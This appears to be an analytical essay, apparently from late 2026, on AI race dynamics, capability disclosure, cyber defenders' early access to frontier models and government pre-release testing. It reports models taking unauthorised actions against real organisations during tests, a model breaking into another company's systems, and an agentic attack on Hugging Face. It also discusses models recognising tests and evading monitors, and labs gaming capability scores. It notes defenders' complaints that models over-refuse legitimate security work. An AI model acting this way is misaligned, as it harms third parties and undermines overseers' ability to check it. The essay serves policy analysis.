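So far, the main argument against openness has been that it helps rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a different one, drawn from a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team $i$ has a capability $c_i$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of

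$$c_i - s_i$$

wins. If the winner's safety level is $s$, its AI is safe with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team wins safely. The number $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=1$, losing is as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At $\mu=1$, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by giving up safety entirely.

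If two teams have capabilities 0.7 and 0.5, with $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, and both know these numbers, the stronger team can't choose full safety, because the weaker one could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. The stronger team would have to keep cutting its own safety until it reached 0.2, where the weaker team could not overtake it even with no safety at all. The risk of disaster is then 80 per cent. In general, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1.

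If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. Knowing the capabilities made this race more dangerous because the teams were closely matched. If their capabilities had been 0.9 and 0.1, knowing them would have reduced the risk to 20 per cent, because its advantage would have let the leader choose a safety level of 0.8.

Averaging over all possible pairs of capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster for two teams:

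| Weight of capability and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=2$, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $\mu=1$, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that danger increases as teams learn more about one another and about themselves. In the table, most of that increase comes from teams learning their own capability, which real labs mostly know already. Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of openness between rivals, which adds risk in the top row, makes no difference in the middle row and lowers risk in the bottom row, where the teams mind losing less.

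*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models a race in which better performance raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead raises that chance a lot. They also found that revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because teams have less reason to cut corners when they discover they are far apart and more reason when they discover they are close.

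This is awkward for the balance-of-power argument, which relies on rivals being close and knowing it, because the race model predicts the least safety under those conditions. But teams in both models can't agree on a minimum safety level and check that everyone keeps to it, which would require information about one another. A losing team also can't sabotage the winner in either model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

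*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation in which states don't try to dominate the world with AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state did make the attempt, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert cyber attacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres.

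This version of the balance doesn't require the other states to have an equally strong model, since wrecking a data centre is much easier than building a better AI. But those states have to notice the project before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that noticing it is harder than the scheme assumes, because a state that watches chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms.

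Later evidence supports him. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, often far fewer, and that people usually overestimate the figure. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Anyone judging Anthropic's progress by the size of its training runs would have misjudged it, though foreign spies may know more than the public does.

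Mistaking a harmless project for a threat could be worse than missing a real one. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a state's spies identify 80 per cent of the real bids but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If the state attacked every flagged project, about 70 per cent of its attacks would hit harmless ones, and the victims might retaliate. Better information would reduce both kinds of error.

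Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections in which AI systems do some of the checking, so that inspectors see less. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe remains, since anyone who knows a data centre well enough to certify it also knows a good deal about how to disable it. Saboteurs face the problem Green and Long describe, because a state that has hidden a flaw in a rival's computers can't demonstrate it without prompting the rival to remove it. The rival therefore has to take the threat on trust. Nuclear deterrence is less vulnerable to this problem, because each side can count the other's missiles and still be unable to stop them.

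### OpenAI publishes its training progress

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI tried a more cooperative form of openness by publishing log-perplexity scores for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model from November. Labs normally treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. The scores appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki. He attributed the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

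He expected new abilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. He also expected models to get better at recognising tests and current methods of checking them to get worse. He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Developers would also agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first used them, whether internally or after release.

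Microsoft replied first. Mowshowitz quotes its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could compare the models directly only because it has OpenAI's test text and splits text into the same tokens.

Differences in how labs split text into tokens can distort scores substantially. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, a score of 0.80 for the first corresponds to about 0.62 for the second. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple common limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the line. OpenAI staff answered that an adjustment is easy and that they weren't proposing a specific rule. Suleyman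 suggested measuring the score per byte of text, which removes most of the problem.

Anthropic took 12 days to reply. Mowshowitz had guessed that securities law might keep it quiet until 14 December, because it had just listed its shares. But on 4 December its chief science officer published Anthropic's own curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, the curve goes back to the first Claude in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was a marked improvement on Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

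Kaplan praised the measure as a research tool but doubted that it would work as a limit. His main objection was that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
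| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, though his proposal also allowed other measurements.

Kaplan's remaining objections are about how labs would respond to a limit. At almost no cost, a lab could train its model to get a worse score without making it weaker. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the abilities of fully trained models, their skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up research.

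Labs could game the score, which is a version of Fearon's problem. Both companies measured their own models, and outsiders can't check the results. While the figures are only a contribution to research, neither lab has much to gain by understating its progress. If a limit were based on them, every lab near it would have a reason to report a worse score, and the others would have a reason to suspect that it had. An outside inspector would then have to check the figures, and would learn things the labs want to hide from one another.

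There is little evidence yet on whether the disclosures made the labs race harder. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November, eight days after OpenAI's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship by at least six weeks, from November to January. Under the race model, Anthropic would have sped up if it had just learned that its rival was close. But the essay may have had nothing to do with the decision, since Anthropic had already mentioned a pretraining delay to Mills by 24 November. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research in the meantime.

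## Does early access let cyber defenders close the gap?

A published score can show that a model is dangerous, but giving defenders the model can help them find and repair flaws. Since April 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders versions of their models that the public could not use. These defenders have found a huge number of flaws, but repairs have been much slower. By November, open-source projects had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic doesn't count how many computers run the repaired versions. Early access has probably narrowed the gap a good deal for large companies that can update their own products, but much less for people who depend on overstretched volunteers or slow updates.

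### The head start

Early access is meant to let defenders use a strong model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that this ability to find flaws would soon spread to people who would misuse it, while securing the world's software might take years.

A simple timeline shows what has to go right. Count the days from when defenders get the model. They release a repair on day $P$, and attackers get a comparable model on day $A$. Every $h$ days, half of the users who still lack the repair install it. If $P$ comes before $A$, the share of users still exposed on day $A$ is

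$$2^{-(A-P)/h}.$$

If $P$ comes after $A$, everyone is exposed when the attackers catch up.

If defenders take 15 days to find and confirm a flaw and 60 days to write the repair, $P$ is 75 days. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, so $A$ is about 120 to 210 days.

| Repair released | Half of remaining users install every | Exposed if attackers need 4 months | Exposed if attackers need 7 months |
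|---|---|---|---|
| Day 75 | 30 days | 35% | 4% |
| Day 75 | 90 days | 71% | 35% |
| Day 135 | 30 days | 100% | 18% |

The repair and installation times are invented, but they show how easily delays use up a head start of several months. If writing the repair takes 120 days instead of 60, that step alone takes up a four-month lead.

The formula also understates the risk to people who install updates slowly. Once developers publish a repair, attackers can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw, which is much easier than finding it from scratch. For anyone who hasn't updated, the danger can therefore rise on day $P$, well before attackers have an equally good model. A head start gives developers time to write repairs in private, but once they publish, users still have to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw.

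### Who can join

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion brought in power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

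In October Anthropic replaced this invitation-only arrangement with a programme to which anyone who does security work can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations, and individuals with a paid account | Two days |
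| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; the US government helps review each application |

Individuals must show government ID. Organisations that want Red Team Access must show evidence of experience, such as professional certifications or credit for a recently published flaw. Anthropic usually records what users do to look for misuse. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access.

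OpenAI's programme began with more people and less powerful models. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, starting with a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. In May it introduced Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models to a smaller group of trusted partners. That group's August model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an ordinary user greater control of the machine. OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Cyber, which its researchers used to search the Linux kernel.

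Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Restricting a model helps defenders only if they are among those given access.

### What the defenders found

The largest figure is Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the count comes from survey data in 33 reports, and partners classified their findings in different ways. Glasswing had about 200 members by then. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater, which is roughly what scaling the 33 reports up to all 200 members would give. But partners with impressive results have more reason to answer a survey, so this estimate could be far too high.

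Most of the findings that people have checked seem to be real. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 open-source findings they reviewed for Anthropic. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, reported that 95 per cent of the 88 findings they assessed were genuine. Anthropic's figure relies on a generous definition of a real flaw, though. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2 per cent includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that a project's maintainers don't intend to fix.

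The severity of the flaws is more doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. Anthropic's count of more than 33,000 high or critical flaws may be similarly inflated if partners relied on the model's own ratings.

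Public records provide some independent evidence that defenders found many more flaws than before. Epoch AI found that more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws were published in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That count covers flaws found in any way, including with other labs' models, so it can't show how much Glasswing contributed.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck was much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where he could trace only 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. His method probably misses most of what partners found in their own products, since a company that repairs its own code has no need to credit Anthropic. Garrity also doubted that Glasswing's discoveries were very dangerous, because attackers had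 used only two of the 442 flaws. But that number would also be low if the head start had worked, because attackers can't do much with a flaw that most users have already repaired.

### How many flaws did they repair?

Anthropic publishes a detailed count only for open-source software, which it scans itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

- 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found
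- 6,376 that outside firms had reviewed, of which they confirmed 6,009
- 5,087 that Anthropic or these firms had reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly without an outside check
- 3,635 that maintainers had acknowledged
- 629 that maintainers had repaired

Maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported to them. That was up from 6 per cent in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports. But between the two dates, maintainers received about 650 new reports a month and repaired about 100. At that rate of repair, they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived.

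The backlog of real flaws is somewhat smaller than the number of reports, because many reports are wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had looked at, 19 weren't security flaws and six were real but minor. Garrity counts the other nine as undecided. If the unchecked reports were wrong as often as curl's, and 94 per cent of the checked ones were real, about 2,300 to 3,200 of the 5,087 reports would describe real flaws. Maintainers would have repaired 20 to 27 per cent of those flaws and would need about one and a half to two years to repair the rest. Experts have inspected curl's code unusually well, so other projects probably have more real flaws and a longer backlog.

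Garrity counts only 217 repairs, based on Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. That is just 15 more than in September, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two, but the ledger probably undercounts, since he found more than twice as many published flaws credited to Anthropic as the ledger marks as fixed. Comparing either number with the 37,966 possible flaws is misleading, because nobody has checked most of those.

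Anthropic says that human review, rather than finding flaws, now limits how fast it can report them. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves, which speeds up reporting but gives them more work. Many maintainers are volunteers, and HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Delay also wastes effort. Garrity found 18 cases in which developers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

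Companies that repair their own products have done much better. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150 and repaired them all. In its May progress report on Glasswing, Anthropic said that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many repairs as usual. But fewer than half of the 33 partner reports included a count of repaired flaws, often because the work was still under way, so nobody can calculate a repair rate for the 129,000. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to "trust us".

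The argument for a head start depends most on how many users have installed the repairs, and there is no overall figure for that. Anthropic warns that its count of 629 repairs doesn't mean users have widely installed them. Some products are easier to update than others. Cloudflare, which found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, runs its own network and can install repairs itself, and browsers usually update automatically. Updates are harder for devices that use wolfSSL, a cryptography library in which Anthropic's scans found a critical flaw that would have let attackers forge security certificates. Billions of devices use the library. Its developers have repaired it, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and somebody installs it, and many cheap devices never get an update.

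### Defenders outside the programmes

A few hundred organisations can protect a lot of people by repairing software that everyone uses. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a hospital outside Glasswing benefits as soon as it updates. But these organisations can't fix the hospital's own mistakes, such as a forgotten old server or a password that opens too many systems. Finding those requires someone to run a strong model on the hospital's network, and most hospitals and water companies have nobody to do it.

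Labs also gain power over an industry by choosing who gets access to their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Governments can interrupt access too, even for defenders abroad who rely on a model and have no say in the decision. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists an earlier notice that Mythos 5 was unavailable, followed by one announcing that the company had restored access for some US organisations after the US government lifted export controls.

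The labs have responded by widening access and by selling what the models find. Since August, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 scans their code and the product lists flaws and suggests repairs. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that these customers get the results but can't use the model directly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar plan to build the company's cyber models into products that defenders already use.

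This seems the right approach for small organisations, which need repairs more than they need a hacking model, but it works only for those that buy the products. Even Defense Access requires security measures such as multi-factor login and frequently replaced access keys. These conditions are sensible, but the organisations that fail to meet them are often the easiest to attack.

### Do safeguards make the models too weak?

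Vetted defenders have complained that the models still refuse legitimate work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face had the same problem in July while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked, and promises to keep reducing these errors.

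Anthropic's own test shows how much the tiers differ. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges and made five attempts at each:

| Access | Result in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Safeguards blocked 46 attempts; the other four succeeded |
| Red Team Access | No blocks; 34 attempts succeeded |

The model succeeds 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards, so users with Red Team Access lose almost none of its capability. The result for Defense Access is harder to judge because the test measures the ability to carry out attacks, which Anthropic wants to block for people whose job is defence. But defenders sometimes have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair urgently. Writing attack code requires Red Team Access, and individuals can't apply for it. An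 independent maintainer can therefore use the model to find and check flaws but may be unable to demonstrate the worst ones.

The safeguards also limit misuse. If Defense Access removed all of them, a criminal with a convincing application would have a nearly unrestricted hacking tool within two days. Anthropic has to balance refusing honest applicants against admitting dishonest ones, and it hasn't published how often it makes either mistake.

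### What attackers can use instead

Attackers can use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 without its safeguards and without applying for access, while defenders who follow the rules wait for approval and may still have requests refused. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding known flaws by August, so that part of the defenders' head start lasted about four months. It was still well behind at building attacks, which gave defenders more time to fix the flaws.

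The head start over other American labs was shorter still. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. From then on, Glasswing's advantage depended on OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5. Attackers who could get past them had a tool nearly as good as the partners'.

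Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right, since weaker models can find many flaws if they search long enough. But AISI's 32-step network test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out complete attacks. If its main advantage was in attacking, keeping it from the public made sense even if doing so gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic claimed.

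The labs' usual reply is that open-weight models make early access more urgent. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it wants trusted defenders to have strong AI before attackers use it at scale. That is a good reason to hurry, but if repairs continue at about 100 a month, defenders will need repairs more than additional discoveries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software or automate the work. OpenAI has a similar project, Patch the Planet, with the security company Trail of Bits. Credits pay for the use of a model, but they don't directly pay maintainers to read its suggestions.

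### Do defenders get the best model?

Defenders in these programmes have usually had something close to the internal frontier, but not the internal frontier itself:

| Date (2026) | Vetted defenders had | The lab also had |
|---|---|---|
| April, Anthropic | Mythos Preview, which staff had used since February | A stronger version of Mythos Preview by May |
| August, OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber, based on GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
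| November, Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 | A newer model that was markedly better |

April was the best case for early access, because partners had a model far ahead of anything the public could use. In November, Mythos 5.2 was the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone could buy, so vetted defenders had fewer restrictions than the public but not a stronger model.

The most worrying case came in August. According to The Next Web, OpenAI held back Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for cyber risk, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber because it judged that model to be below that level. This is a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it gives defenders the weaker model when the stronger one is most dangerous. Sol and Astra performed so differently on AISI's well-protected simulated network that a company testing its own network with GPT-5.6-Cyber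 in August might have found no way in and still been vulnerable to Astra. OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers in September, just over three weeks later.

Each new model also finds flaws that the previous one missed. In Anthropic's test of how many known flaws its models can rediscover, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent. If Mythos 5.2 found everything that Mythos 5.1 did, it also found about half of what Mythos 5.1 missed. Defenders who had repaired everything that Mythos 5.1 could find would have to search again with Mythos 5.2.

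A weaker model can still protect against a stronger one if the stronger one relies on ordinary flaws. No early-access programme offered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face thought a capable human could have found the flaws the model used, so a thorough search with a public model might have found them first.

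## Does early access let governments and outside evaluators close the gap?

Governments and outside evaluators mostly want early access to find out what a model can do, whereas cyber defenders want to use the model. Labs usually give governments and evaluators a few days or weeks with a model that is close to release. They learn a good deal about the strongest models this way, but the access does little to help them resist one, and it mostly excludes models that labs use internally and don't plan to sell.

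### What testers get

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States both test models before release, with the labs' permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not cover other frontier labs or provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI announced an agreement with three more companies in the spring of 2026, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that a May NIST announcement about testing unreleased models had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 2 June.

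These institutes can run tests that customers can't. AISI, for example, has tested models with their safeguards against misuse switched off. AISI, the US government and private testers also looked for ways around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before Anthropic launched it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the total effort, including Anthropic's own, at thousands of hours.

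Private evaluators often get much less access. In July, some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now had days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blamed the fact that access is voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side."

A cap on the number of prompts matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 10,000. Testers who can try 5,000 prompts have a 39 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, while a million users trying one prompt each would see it about 100 times. Good tests are also getting expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder hacking test. It would have had to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian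 and North Korean governments.

Having more testers also creates more places where a test can go wrong. In July AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during hacking tests, with some safeguards off, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that a setup mistake by the security company Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems.

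### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order meant to make such testing more regular. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A May draft kept it voluntary but allowed 90 days, and Gold's industry sources said that many AI companies wanted less time. The Washington Times (2026) adds the less self-interested worry that a long American review could stop labs from sharing models with allied countries that do their own testing.

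The final terms are in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
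- Developers may work with the government to choose those partners.
- Nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval.

Under the order, the window ends when the lab first gives access to outside partners, though news reports usually describe it as the 30 days before public release. Partners can get access long before the public does. Some of Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview weeks before the company announced it in April, and the public still couldn't use it in late June.

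Because the scheme is voluntary, the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after signing the order, the Trump administration used export control law to take two models off the market. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for every customer.

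The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's hacking ability. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the warning. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, that it had turned up only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government doesn't seem to have examined it widely before acting. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not done a review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

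On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

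Both restrictions ended within weeks. News broke on 26 June that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). About 100 American organisations regained access. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively (Engadget, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

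The June directive widened the gap between internal and public access while it lasted. It barred foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have continued while customers, including cyber defenders, lost access. As worded, it also covered AISI's foreign staff, who had helped test Fable's safeguards only weeks before. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned on X that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy for the global AI race "at our peril". In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", which the article took to mean that investors might value AI labs less. Both were worried about delayed releases, but delaying only the release also gives a lab more time alone with its best model.

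### The framework nobody can read

A voluntary framework replaced these improvised restrictions, and the White House says it finished it by the 1 August deadline. It didn't publish the framework, and the threshold for covered models is classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Companies saw the text at a meeting on 4 August but could not copy or photograph it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology in a post quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

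Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would review the models.

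Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan took this to mean that the lab's own staff would have to limit their use of the model. If so, it would be a rare government restriction on internal deployment. But the rule more likely applies to government employees. The order calls for protections against insider risk and intellectual-property theft when the government gets access, and few labs would volunteer to stop using their best model for a month.

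In September, Axios' follow-up *Scoop* (2026) reported that industry sources still didn't know who would review the models or exactly which ones counted. Labs were cooperating anyway. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July and, AFP reported, to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September.

### How late the government's copy arrives

The dates of known models give an idea of how far the government would be behind a lab's staff. The table assumes that each lab used the full 30 days, counted back from the date it announced or released the model.

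| Model | Lab's staff had it | Announced or released | Earliest government access | Government's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 8 March | 12 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late July, by Willison's guess | 3 September | 4 August | About a week |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended in July | Not by 5 November | 6 October | More than two months |
| OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face attack | By July | No release planned | Never | No limit |

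The delay is short for a flagship model headed to customers. It might have been zero for Mythos Preview if Anthropic had counted the 30 days back from the first partner's access. In practice it could also be longer, because officials want nearly finished models and 30 days is a maximum. But a scheme tied to release would have given the government GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI's staff got it, and would never have provided the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

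METR had made this criticism in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argued that testing before release suits products such as cars, where the main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can do harm before it has any customers, because thieves may steal it, staff may misuse it or it may pursue goals of its own. METR wanted labs to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made the same point after the July attack, writing that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

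### Testing a model and having one

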